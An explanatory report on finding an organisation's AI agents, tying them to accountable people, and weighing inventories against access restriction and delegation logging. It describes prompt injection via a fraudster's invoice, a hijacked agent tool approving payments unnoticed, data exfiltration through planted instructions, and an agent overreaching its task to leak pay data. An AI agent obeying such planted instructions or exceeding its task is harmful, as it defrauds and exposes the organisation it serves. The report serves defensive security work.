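# Agent discovery and attribution: finding an organisation's AI agents and tying each to an accountable person

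## What agent discovery and attribution are

Agent discovery means finding an organisation's AI agents, including those nobody registered. Agent attribution means tying each agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. An AI agent here is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or other programs. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can search a mailbox, change a customer record or pay a bill. Employees can set up agents, and suppliers ship products with agents built in, so a company can easily have more agents than anyone there knows about. Security teams use the term "shadow agent" for an agent that runs without the organisation's approval or knowledge.

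Suppose Ana works in the accounts department of a mid-sized company. She uses a no-code builder, a tool for assembling software from menus and plain-language instructions, to make an agent that reads emailed supplier invoices, matches them with purchase orders and enters the payments in the accounting system. She connects the agent to her mailbox and the accounting system with her own account. It works well, so she shares it with five colleagues, but the security team never hears of it.

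### What an agent consists of and where it can live

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as software in which a model repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and observes the outcome. They do not count software without this loop as an agent. A program around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and access to other services.

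An investigator who finds Ana's agent would want to examine five parts of it. The model most likely belongs to an outside vendor, and many unrelated agents run on the same one, so identifying it does little to establish whose agent this is. The instructions are the text Ana wrote about how to treat an invoice. The tools are the functions the model can call, such as "search mailbox" or "create payment". The credentials give those tools access to the mailbox and the accounting system. The memory holds whatever the agent stores between tasks, perhaps a list of suppliers whose invoices tend to contain errors. Some agents can also start other agents to do part of a job, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* points out, so the number of agents in a company can change during a single task. Six security agencies from five countries wrote that guidance in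 2026.

Where an agent runs largely determines who could know about it. A programmer's coding agent may run on a laptop under the programmer's user account, with access to everything the programmer can open. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this arrangement lets the agent impersonate the user and makes it hard to keep a central record of agents. Ana's agent runs in a no-code builder. *AI Agent Discovery*, an article by Bhagyashree for the security vendor Akto, names Microsoft's Copilot Studio, n8n and Salesforce's Agentforce as tools in which business staff create agents that work on live company data before any security review. Other agents are built into business applications, such as the system that holds customer records. Software developers also run agents in the company's cloud accounts, on services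 such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

Each of these platforms may list the agents it hosts. But according to Bhagyashree, a cloud provider's list covers only that provider's own agents, and a business application's list covers only the agents within that application. Akto sells a product that spans several platforms, so it has a commercial reason to stress this gap. Still, one supplier's console seems unlikely to show agents running on a competitor's platform.

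### Credentials in plain words

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. The most basic kind that agents use is the API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so it does not prove who sent the request. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to their data without sharing their password. When Ana clicks "connect" in the builder, her browser opens the accounting system's own login page. She signs in and sees a list of the permissions the application is requesting, called scopes. When she approves them, the accounting system issues a token to the builder. From then on, the agent's requests include that token, whether or not Ana is at her desk. Her standing permission is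 called an OAuth grant, and it can remain in force after she has lost interest in the agent or forgotten it exists.

A service account is an account that belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Security staff group these accounts with API keys and applications' access grants under the name non-human identities. Companies have used service accounts for decades. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that developers usually create long-lived credentials for them, bury the credentials in configuration files and attach permanent permissions that nobody reviews. It argues that agents make this worse because they choose their actions while running, based on inputs their developers never saw, and can hand work to other agents. Its preferred remedy is to give every agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically and which expires within minutes.

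Ana did something more ordinary and let the agent use her account. Microsoft documents this arrangement for Copilot Studio, where the person who builds an agent can attach a tool with their own credentials. Everyone who later uses the agent then reaches the connected service through the builder's account. Microsoft warns that users may see data or take actions for which only the builder has permission. The product allows this by default, but an administrator can switch it off, and every user must then sign in with their own account. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because no user is present to sign in. Elsewhere Microsoft recommends the builder's credentials for low-risk uses, such as looking up a weather forecast, and user sign-in where only certain people should have access to the data. By that advice, an invoice agent should make each colleague sign in, but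 the default setting left that choice to Ana.

### What an inventory entry contains

An agent inventory is the maintained list of an organisation's agents, with each one's owner, credentials, tools and reach. Bhagyashree's version of an entry covers who created and who owns the agent, its business purpose, the applications and data it connects to, its OAuth scopes and credentials, who can use it, and whether it is active, unauthorised or orphaned (still running after its owner has gone). *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes a scheme for governing the identities of AI systems, adds a permanent identifier that ties the agent to its model version and configuration and appears in every log entry. For Ana's agent the result might look like this:

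| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | agent-0417 |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices with purchase orders and enter payments |
| Creator | Ana, accounts department |
| Owner | Ana |
| Where it runs | The company's no-code builder |
| Model | Vendor's name and model version |
| Connected systems | Ana's mailbox; the accounting system |
| Credentials | Two OAuth grants from Ana's account |
| Permissions | Read mail; read purchase orders; create and approve payments up to €10,000 |
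| Users | Ana and five colleagues |
| Status | Active; no security review |

No standard form for such an entry exists yet. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST, put the question to industry in February: which facts about an agent does its identity need to include, and should they stay fixed or change with each task? The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November 2026. (The "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term the page now uses for AI.)

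An inventory becomes a registry when other systems consult it to allow or refuse access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations keep a registry, compare it with the live agents from time to time, and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. If Ana's agent were missing from an inventory, it would go on paying invoices. A registry could stop it, but only if the accounting system could tell the agent's requests from Ana's, which it may not be able to do. South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent's identity today is often only a client ID, a label for the connecting application. In Ana's case, that label might identify the builder but not which of the many agents inside it sent the request.

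### Four people an investigator may be looking for

Suppose the invoice agent pays €8,000 to a supplier that doesn't exist. Someone at the company asks whose agent it was, and the question could mean any of four things.

Ana created the agent, so she is the person to ask why it works the way it does. She moved to another department in the spring, and her former manager, Carla, took over the agent. Carla is now its owner, which means she answers for it and may change it or shut it down. On the day of the payment, a colleague, Ben, typed "clear this week's invoices", so he is the person who requested the action. The accounting system accepted the payment because the agent presented the token from Ana's old grant, so the agent acted on Ana's authority even though she had stopped working with invoices months earlier.

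Each name is useful for something different. Carla can stop the agent tonight. Ben can say what he asked for and which invoices he had in front of him. Revoking Ana's grant cuts the agent off from the accounting system, even if nobody can reach Carla. A company that knows only the creator would phone Ana, who might not be able to explain a payment that Ben requested.

Sometimes no employee requested the action. If the agent runs every night on a schedule, nobody asked for that particular payment. If a fraudster hid instructions to the model in an invoice, an attack called prompt injection, the instruction to pay came from outside the company.

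Ben may also lack permission to approve payments himself. If so, the agent has become a confused deputy, a program that someone uses to do things they lack the privileges to do themselves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a malicious case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Every action takes place under the trusted agent's identity, so the logs look normal and the attack takes longer to detect.

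Products use the word "owner" differently. Microsoft divides the role in Entra Agent ID, the service in which companies register identities for their agents. An "owner" is a technical administrator who manages settings and credentials. Having one is optional, and it can be another piece of software. A "sponsor" is the businessperson accountable for the agent's purpose, who can disable the agent but cannot change its settings. Every agent identity needs at least one sponsor, and when an employee creates an agent identity through an application without naming a sponsor, that employee automatically becomes the sponsor. The creator and sponsor are therefore often the same person at first, and the record becomes inaccurate if Ana later moves on and no one updates it. Below, "owner" has the ordinary meaning it had for Carla.

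### Attributing an agent and attributing an action

Identifying Carla is agent attribution, and one accurate line in an inventory is enough to record it. Identifying Ben and Ana is action attribution, which means tying a single action to the person who requested it or whose authority it used. This requires a new record each time the agent does something. The company could have every field in the table above correct and still not know who asked for the €8,000 payment.

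Booth and colleagues' plan for the NIST project separates the two, with linking users to agents as one area of work and linking actions to agents as another. Ordinary logs tend to mix them up. South reports that when an agent makes a request on a user's behalf, the log often looks just as if the user had made it, so the accounting system would show that Ana approved the payment. South proposes a token with two identifiers, one for the user who gave the authority and one for the agent that acted. This would only partly help here, because the log would show Ana and the invoice agent but not Ben, unless the builder kept its own record of who was typing.

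Reid and colleagues divide attribution slightly differently, into causal attribution (which agent brought about an outcome) and principal attribution (who authorised what the agent did). In their account, the link to a person breaks in three ways: several people share the credential or it belongs to no one, an agent serves several people and nobody logs which of them each task was for, or the company's identity system never connected the agent with a person. Ana's agent has some form of all three problems. Reid and colleagues think mature standards can already close these gaps. South is less confident about agents that serve a group, for which no widely used protocol exists.

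All of this assumes that the agent and the damage are inside one company. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that when an agent harms an outsider, the victim can see the hostile traffic and the AI vendor has the logs that lead to an account, but neither has an efficient way to match the two.

### The other meaning of "agent discovery"

Agent discovery here means the security team's search for agents like Ana's. Software developers also use the term for the way one agent finds another to work with. The best-known method is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google published in April 2025. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* compares the protocol's central document, the Agent Card, to a business card. The card gives an agent's name, provider and skills, and the address where other programs can reach it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that an agent's operator puts the card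 at a fixed web address, where any other agent can fetch it before handing over a task. This method works for agents whose operators want them found. Ana never published a card, and most people with a shadow agent have no reason to.

### The question of order

Suppose the security team at Ana's company suspects that agents like hers exist and has time for one project this quarter. It could search for the agents and list them with a name beside each. It could instead switch off builders' credentials across the whole no-code tool. That would take Ana's authority away from Ben even if nobody knew the invoice agent existed, but it would also break every scheduled agent that some department relies on. Or it could improve the logs so that they record the person behind each action. A well-run company would want all three eventually, but people in the field disagree about whether discovery and attribution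 should come before the other controls.

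## The case for making an inventory first

Many security vendors would tell Ana's company to begin by finding and listing its agents. In *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, Sander (2026) writes, "You cannot lock down things you don't know exist." Sander recommends that a company list its models, its agents, the credentials they use and the MCP servers that give them tools (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software). In Sander's view, every later control depends on that list. Sander writes for Astrix, which sells security for non-human identities and so gains if customers agree. But the argument is older than Astrix's products and should be judged on its merits.

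### The argument, step by step

The first reason to make an inventory is that nobody can revoke a credential they don't know about. If Ana resigned, the company would close her account that afternoon, but an API key for the accounting system that she had pasted into the no-code builder might keep working. The security writer kenhuangus makes the same point about programmers' access tokens in *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*. An agent that holds one can keep acting as the programmer long after that person has changed jobs.

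This is hard to dispute for a particular key, but it is a weaker argument for an inventory of agents than it seems. The company has to know about the key, and the accounting system may keep a list of the keys it has issued without any mention of agents. A company can also make credentials expire after an hour or a day, so that a forgotten one stops working by itself.

Nobody can judge how dangerous an agent is without knowing what it can reach. An agent described as "matches invoices with purchase orders" poses a greater risk than its description suggests if it can also approve payments of up to €10,000. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), a healthcare practitioner said that a shared agent could open patient records to colleagues who have no access of their own. Another interviewee wanted a map of connections to the second and third degree, because an agent may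 reach a system through another agent.

A list of names and owners would show none of this. So the step supports a detailed inventory, which takes far longer to compile than a headcount. The step also leaves open limiting what agents can reach without assessing each one. The company could immediately ban all agents from approving payments, even without knowing how many do. But it would need a good inventory to know whose work the ban would stop.

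Finally, someone has to be entitled to order a shutdown. Okta, which sells identity management for agents, wants every agent to have a person or team responsible for it, so that there is a clear route to a decision when something goes wrong. Elsayed and Jones found that practitioners were worried about agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear owner to hit the "kill switch".

This seems the weakest step, because the right to stop an agent needn't come from a record about that agent. One company-wide rule could let the security analyst on duty suspend any agent during an incident, and the analyst could then stop the invoice agent without having heard of Carla. Carla's judgement would still help, because she knows whether it is safe to stop the agent halfway through a batch and which suppliers would go unpaid. That matters a good deal if the alarm turns out to be false.

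kenhuangus has a further argument, about emergencies that nobody foresaw. In 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a piece of logging software that sits inside a great many other programs. Companies that had never listed their software components could not say whether they used Log4j, let alone where. The remedy was the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, and kenhuangus wants the equivalent for agents. If someone found a serious flaw in the no-code builder's link to accounting systems, Ana's company would need to know that same day which agents used it. Expiring keys and payment limits would not answer that question. The comparison does flatter the inventory a little, though. A copy of Log4j stays where it is until someone replaces it, while an agent may start, do its work and disappear between two scans.

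### Necessary, sufficient or first

Supporters of an inventory often don't distinguish between the claims that a company needs one, that having one is enough, and that it must come before anything else.

None of the writers above says outright that an inventory is enough. Sander insists that every action on a protected resource must pass a fixed authorisation check, whatever the model outputs. Okta follows registration with least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and a log of every action. They are right not to stop at the inventory, because even with a perfect entry for Ana's agent, the company would still have paid €8,000 to a supplier that doesn't exist.

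Whether an inventory is necessary depends on the task. The company needs some record to phone Carla, or to tell an auditor how many agents handle personal data. But some controls work without one. If the accounting system accepts payments only from approved agents, it will refuse an unapproved agent even if nobody has discovered it. kenhuangus argues that controls such as approved-tool lists cannot apply to an agent nobody knows about, which is wrong for controls of this kind.

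Such a system needs a list of the agents the company permits, which someone can write at a desk. A list of the agents that exist is much harder to make, because someone has to find them. "You can't secure what you can't see" is an argument for this second list, but the system can refuse unknown agents without it. The important exception is an agent like Ana's, which uses a person's identity and so may not look unknown. The company may have to search for agents of that kind.

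That leaves the claim about timing, which has a longer history than AI agents do.

### The origin in asset management

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, publishes a widely used set of 18 security controls. In version 8.1, CIS (2025) makes the first control an inventory of hardware and the second an inventory of software. It argues that attackers constantly scan for machines that a company has connected but not yet secured, and that a company without a full software inventory cannot tell whether it is running vulnerable programs. A hardware entry gives the machine's name and address, its owner and department, and whether the company has approved it. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) applies the same 18 controls to agents.

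CIS also publishes instructions for measuring how well a company carries out the first control. The assessor compares the approved list with all the devices that staff or scans have detected. Any detected device that isn't on the approved list counts as unauthorised, and the company must have a weekly process for dealing with such devices, for instance by removing them from the network. A company that detects 200 devices, 180 of them on its approved list, scores 90% for accuracy. A device that nobody has detected is missing from both lists and cannot lower the score. A company that measured its agent inventory this way could therefore score 100% without having detected Ana's agent, which would go on paying invoices.

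CIS once arranged its controls as a sequence for companies to work through, starting with an inventory. It dropped this approach in version 7.1 as too simplistic. Some companies, especially small ones, struggled with the early items and never reached later ones, such as the backups that would let them recover from ransomware. CIS now sorts its recommendations into three groups according to a company's resources and risks. The starter group includes a basic inventory, unique passwords, prompt removal of access when people leave, and regular software updates. CIS gives no figures for how many companies got stuck, but its experience is the nearest thing to a field trial of working strictly in order from the inventory onwards.

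CIS has not been entirely consistent about this. Its *Guide to Asset Classes* (2025) says that knowing one's environment comes before implementing any other safeguard. The assessment instructions suggest a way to reconcile the two positions, because they list each safeguard's dependencies. The basic inventory has none, so a company can start it on the first day. The automated discovery tool depends on a process for configuring systems securely. If Ana's company followed that order for agents, it would ask each department which agents it runs, and read the lists its platforms already keep, well before buying a scanner.

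In the CIS Controls, the closest equivalent to an agent is a service account. CIS wants each service account to have an assigned owner who is responsible for how software uses it. It says even the smallest companies should list all their accounts, including service accounts, but it expects the fuller record, with the owning department, purpose and a review date, only from companies that employ people to manage their IT. CIS also advises disabling any account after 45 days without activity. This would remove access from some forgotten agents, but not from one that pays invoices every week.

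The other standard reference is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) sorts security work into six functions, including Identify, which includes knowing what assets an organisation has, and Protect, which includes controlling access. The description of Protect begins "Once assets and risks are identified and prioritized", which gives some support to making an inventory first. But NIST also states that the order of the functions does not imply sequence or importance, and that organisations should address them concurrently.

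NIST has since drafted a version for AI, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which gives each recommendation a priority from 1, the most urgent, to 3. For protecting AI systems, a map of the organisation's network traffic and an inventory of its data each get a 1, ahead of inventories of software and systems (2) and hardware (3). NIST calls these ratings subjective, adds that a 3 does not mean unimportant, and warns that the draft may change significantly.

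### What the six cyber agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is the most authoritative official support for keeping a list of agents, and it describes a stricter version than most vendors do.

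The agencies want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, with its own identity and its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. When an agent contacts another agent or a service, the two should authenticate each other. The agencies also recommend a registry that ties each identity to the roles it may perform. Organisations should periodically check the registry against the live agents and refuse any that aren't listed.

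The refusal provides most of the protection, because it stops even agents that nobody has found. The periodic check catches what the refusal can't, such as an entry for an agent that has stopped running, or a running agent that got in without an entry. The agencies don't explain how to establish which agents are running. That may be easy for a system whose developers built every agent, but it is the hard part for a company with many people like Ana.

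The agencies probably had the easier case in mind, since their recommendation appears in a chapter on designing agents that is addressed mainly to developers. A team building a payment system out of a dozen cooperating agents can issue a certificate for each and register them all. Ana, who assembled her agent from menus, had no certificate to issue and no registry to use.

The agencies also don't rank the registry first. It takes up two of the six bullet points under identity management, in a document with more than a hundred recommendations. They describe strict least privilege, not the registry, as "critical". An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents, including strong authentication, minimal access, credentials that expire when the job is done and a tested incident response plan, but it doesn't list an inventory. CISA's announcement (2026)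 also leaves out an inventory when it summarises the main recommendations, though it mentions limits on agents' access, strong identity management, human oversight and continuous monitoring. The agencies may have taken an inventory for granted, because they also tell organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks.

Their support for naming an owner is weaker still. They want policies to define who is legally accountable for agents and who owns the risk, and they want organisations to assign responsibility for errors. But they do not ask for each registry entry to name a person. A company could follow all their advice on registries and still have no record that Carla is accountable for the invoice agent.

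### What practitioners and vendors say

Elsayed and Jones provide the main research evidence that practitioners want an inventory. They interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and subject experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and drew on a survey of 370 executives involved in governing AI. They report a "near-universal consensus" among the practitioners that companies need a registry showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One interviewee said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

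That quotation supports starting with the list. But the consensus was about what companies need for explainability, by which the paper mostly means being able to trace what agents did and why. The interviewees were not comparing an inventory with tighter access as ways to limit the damage from a compromised agent. The survey doesn't show which is better for that either. Of the executives surveyed, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block agents for breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones give no comparable figure for inventories, so their case for the registry rests on the ten interviews.

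The paper describes its method in one sentence and does not explain how the interviewees were chosen. Both authors work at Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and they say the views of the company's own governance experts significantly informed the findings. Some of the consensus may therefore come from people whose employer profits from it.

The same caution applies to most of those who argue hardest for starting with an inventory. Astrix and Okta sell products for managing agents' identities, and Akto sells one for finding agents across platforms. TraceForce, which makes software that detects agents on programmers' machines, sponsored the article by kenhuangus, which uses that software as its main demonstration. CIS sells no such product, but experts from Astrix and Cequence, a company that secures the interfaces between programs, coauthored its guides to AI (CIS, 2026). Sander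 describes Astrix as the principal author of the guide on agents.

The argument may still be right, and CIS was making it about hardware and software before companies had AI agents to list. But NIST and the six agencies, which have nothing to sell, recommend inventories without insisting that they come first. The vendors do insist on that order, but they don't compare companies that listed their agents first with companies that began by restricting access.

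## The cases for restricting access first and for recording delegation first

Some people in the field think Ana's company should make its important systems refuse any caller they don't recognise before it builds an inventory of its agents. Others think it should first record who asked for each of an agent's actions and whose authority the agent used. Vendors argue loudest for both approaches, as they do for the inventory, but people with no product to sell also support each one.

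### Restricting access first

hoop.dev's *Shadow AI in autonomous agent* states the access-first view most bluntly. An engineer needs only a few lines of code and a credential to create an agent. By the time a central team has written its registry, hoop.dev argues, three more agents exist that aren't in it. It therefore recommends that companies put a checkpoint, a type of product hoop.dev makes, on every route to their important systems and issue identities to the agents they approve. An agent without such an identity can't reach those systems, whether or not the company knows it exists.

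The argument for restricting access first is still a good one. A scan that finds 90% of agents leaves the rest with all the access they had before. A checkpoint in front of the accounting system stops every unapproved agent that tries to use it, including those employees build later. A company also has far fewer important systems than agents, and it usually knows which systems those are. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. That figure covers every kind of software account and key, so it isn't a count of agents, but it gives some idea of how much a security team would have to sort through.

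hoop.dev attaches two conditions. The checkpoint must be the only way in, and it must sit where no agent can change its settings. It adds a practical warning: if approved access takes a ticket and three days, engineers will copy a credential from somewhere and go around.

The idea is older than AI agents. Companies used to guard the edge of their network and trust whatever was already inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, compares this to an airport, where passengers and staff mingle freely once they have passed security. Under zero trust, being inside the network earns no trust, and the company checks requests as close as it can to each resource it protects. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. The decision can depend on the account, the state of the device, the time of day and how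 the caller has behaved before. Access lasts for one session, covers only what the task needs and doesn't carry over to other systems. The accounting system could then let Ana's agent read purchase orders but refuse its request, made at three in the morning, to approve a payment.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* extends this to agents by treating an agent's tools, its memory and the model it calls as resources that need the same checks. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform built this way. Each agent receives a cryptographic certificate when it starts, a gateway passes that identity to every service the agent calls, and the agent can reach only what a policy explicitly permits. The platform keeps tool passwords outside the environment where the agent runs, so a malicious instruction can't get the agent to reveal them. These controls don't apply to agents that someone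 starts outside the platform.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar line in interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach on the machine and over the network. Where possible, the network should block all connections by default except those the agent needs. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any person's, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. A proxy can add the credential to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds it.

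The NCSC also grades network access in four levels, as described in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). At level 1 an agent can reach the whole internet. Level 2 limits it to approved destinations, and level 3 to the service that runs its model. At level 4 it can reach nothing outside the sandbox, because the model runs inside it too. Heaton, who works for a technology consultancy, points out that network limits matter even for an agent that can only read. If the agent can see private data, read text from strangers and open web addresses, a malicious document can contain instructions to put the data into an address the agent visits. Level 2 prevents this unless the attacker can collect data from an approved destination.

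Ana's agent could run at level 2, with the mailbox, the accounting system and the model's service as its approved destinations. It could then no longer send supplier records to a stranger's website, but it could still pay €8,000 to a supplier that doesn't exist, because the accounting system is an approved destination.

The NCSC does not oppose inventories. Turner says it was writing mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, and those organisations presumably know what they are building. Default-deny networking would help against a shadow agent, because a network can refuse connections from software nobody has heard of, but sandboxing would not, because a company has to know an agent exists before it can sandbox it. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC also wants named people or groups to be responsible for what agents do. It also wants organisations to be able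 to "pull the plug" at once, which may mean cutting the agent off from the network and from its model as well as stopping the program.

Restricting access first has a weakness even when the controls are installed properly. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which applies zero trust to agents on supercomputers, warns that checking who is asking is necessary but insufficient. An attacker can hijack an agent that has logged in correctly, and the identity check won't stop the attacker because the agent still passes it. Narrow permissions limit what the attacker can then do.

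### Recording delegation first

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) uses an example to show how an agent can stray from its task while staying within its permissions. A user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales file and searches the customer database, which seems reasonable, but then it reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a widely read Slack channel. A checkpoint would allow every step if the agent's access covered it, and even a perfect inventory entry for the agent would not reveal the problem. A record that ties all four steps to the sales request would reveal it.

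Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Creator Visibility* (2026) describes a case closer to Ana's. An analyst with no access to Salesforce, a widely used customer database, gets customer records by questioning an agent that runs on an administrator's login. A list of agents and their creators would not show that the analyst had asked. Obsidian sells an inventory, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much a static one misses, though it also sells the monitoring that would detect what is missed.

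Mishra and Sharad make the most rigorous argument for this view. They work at Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells software for analysing logs. They define a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a user or service gives to an agent, and ask whether an investigator could work out afterwards which actions fell under which delegation. Suppose a log shows that one agent, working for one user, read a document, searched a Slack channel, read a second document, posted a draft summary to the channel and wrote a report, all within a short time. An investigator who grouped these actions by time would see one task, while grouping them by tool would give two, one for documents and one for Slack. In this example, tracing software, which labels chains of linked calls, gives each action a separate label, so grouping by label would give five tasks.

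The general result goes as follows. Call the logged actions *E* and the delegations *D*. The investigator wants a relation *R* ⊆ *D* × *E*, which pairs each action with the delegation that authorised it. If no field in the log depends on the delegation, then two different relations *R* and *R*′ can produce exactly the same log, and no amount of analysis will reveal which is true. With two delegations and five actions there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to pair them up, and the log fits all of them. (An earlier example in the paper, with six actions, doesn't work, because its two supposedly different groupings pick out the same three of them, but the result doesn't depend on it.)

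This argument only shows that nobody can read delegations directly from a log that doesn't record them. Other fields in the log are often enough to identify the delegation. If an agent serves one person and finishes each task before starting another, its name and the time are probably enough. It is harder to identify the delegation when tasks overlap or several people share the agent, as Ana's colleagues do.

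Mishra and Sharad also simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to test three ordinary ways of grouping log entries. In one type of work, where a single delegation typically split into 35 unconnected chains of actions, the first method recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's actions. The other two typically recovered all of them, but scored 169 and 1,543 on a measure of ambiguity where 1 is perfect. In another type of work, where each delegation's actions usually formed one connected chain, the first method typically recovered everything with no ambiguity. Ordinary logs can therefore be good enough for simple tasks, but a simulation can't show how often real agents do work that splits into many chains.

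Their remedy is a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches a delegation identifier to each action as it happens. If the agent starts another agent, the gateway links the new delegation to the original one. If the gateway can't match an action to a delegation, it records "unknown" so that nobody mistakes a missing record for an action without a delegation.

Researchers outside the security companies had been moving toward a similar position for some time. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed that an outside service should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, which person it is acting for, and what that person has permitted. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds what may be the best argument against relying on a static list. An agent can find new tools and other agents while it works, so nobody can say in advance what the system consists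 of, and the "connected systems" line in an inventory could be out of date within hours. Each action therefore has to be checked at the time of the request against both the agent's identity and the authority it has inherited. South notes that one agent may also switch between working independently and working for a user.

Recording delegation doesn't stop a payment by itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation proper, which limits the authority passed on. Only the limits can stop a payment, and they are a form of access control. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their scheme doesn't judge intentions. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice and the agent obeyed it while working for Ben, the record would list the payment under Ben's delegation.

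The scheme also has gaps that only the other approaches can fill. An action that bypasses the gateway leaves no record. At best, the company could notice that a tool had stopped sending the records it expected, and for that it needs a list of tools. Making agents use the gateway requires access control, which Mishra and Sharad leave out of their scheme.

### How the inventory's supporters can reply

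Their best support comes from NIST. In the same document that sets out zero trust, NIST tells organisations to survey their equipment, users, data flows and ways of working before introducing it. NIST expects that if the survey is incomplete, the checkpoint will usually block legitimate work, especially where staff run systems the IT department doesn't know about.

The company could still write its list of permitted agents without first checking which ones are running, but NIST's warning shows what could happen. Ana's agent would stop, as intended, but so would the invoices, and the security team would learn of the agent from angry suppliers. This is a serious objection for anyone who has to keep the company running. It's weaker on security grounds, because the mistake denies access rather than granting it. NIST also concedes that a complete inventory may be impossible, and advises organisations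 to get good at identifying things quickly as they turn up.

Access that already exists is a harder problem for the access-first view. Suppose the no-code builder and the accounting system both run on their suppliers' servers. The agent's requests then travel from one supplier to the other without crossing the company's network, so a gateway there would not intercept them. Ana's OAuth grant still works, and somebody has to find it before anyone can revoke it. For agents already running, hoop.dev suggests routing their access through the checkpoint, but a company can do that only for access it knows about. An administrator could instead cancel every outside application's grant to the accounting system at once, without knowing what any of them was for. That would work, but it would also break anything else that relied on one.

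A gate is also less effective when agents use borrowed identities. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If an unknown agent presents a known key, the gate has no basis for refusing it. Shared keys also weaken delegation records, since a gateway can't tie a request to the right person using only a key that twenty people share.

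For the access-first side, hoop.dev replies with "Containment first, discovery for free." It argues that once every request passes through one checkpoint, the checkpoint's log becomes the inventory that people had failed to compile by hand. SC Media's *Closing the AI control gap* makes the same case on behalf of F5, another vendor, whose product monitors network traffic, lists the AI services it detects and blocks those that break policy. NIST describes a more cautious version, in which an organisation runs a new checkpoint in a reporting-only mode. The checkpoint lets most requests through, logs them and compares them with the draft policy.

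This seems right, and it takes less work than sending round a questionnaire. But while a checkpoint lets most requests through, it helps to find agents and gives little protection. It lists only the agents whose requests pass through it. An agent that runs once a quarter may not appear in a month's log, and one that uses Ana's login will appear as Ana. The registry that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, which lists agents and blocks any that aren't listed, has the same limits.

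The vendors accept much of each other's case. hoop.dev tells customers to keep an inventory but not to rely on it as the control. The Hacker News' *Seeing AI Agents Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that enforcement matters most, but still calls finding the agents a necessary first step. The vendors disagree mainly about where a security team with limited time should spend most of it, and the answer depends more on facts about agents than on principles.

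### Four questions of fact

The argument that agents appear too quickly for any list to keep up depends on how complete the scans are. It is much weaker if scans find nearly every agent and detect new ones within a day or so. If they miss a third of the agents, the company needs something that works on agents it hasn't found.

An organisation may be unable to establish who owns an agent after finding it. Obsidian reports that one company's security team discovered 377 Microsoft Copilot agents it had not been tracking, and nobody could say who had built them. A list of those agents without their owners' names would still help the team decide what to switch off, but not whom to contact first.

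The case for recording delegation first depends heavily on what attribution can show when several people use one agent. A record that reliably distinguished Ben's request from Ana's authority would be very useful to an investigator. If the record shows only that one of six people was probably involved, the company might do better to give each of them a separate agent.

When an attacker takes over an agent, an inventory might let the company stop the agent sooner, tight permissions might leave the attacker with less to take, and delegation records might show which payments to reverse. A company choosing among these measures would want to know how much, if at all, each one reduces the damage.

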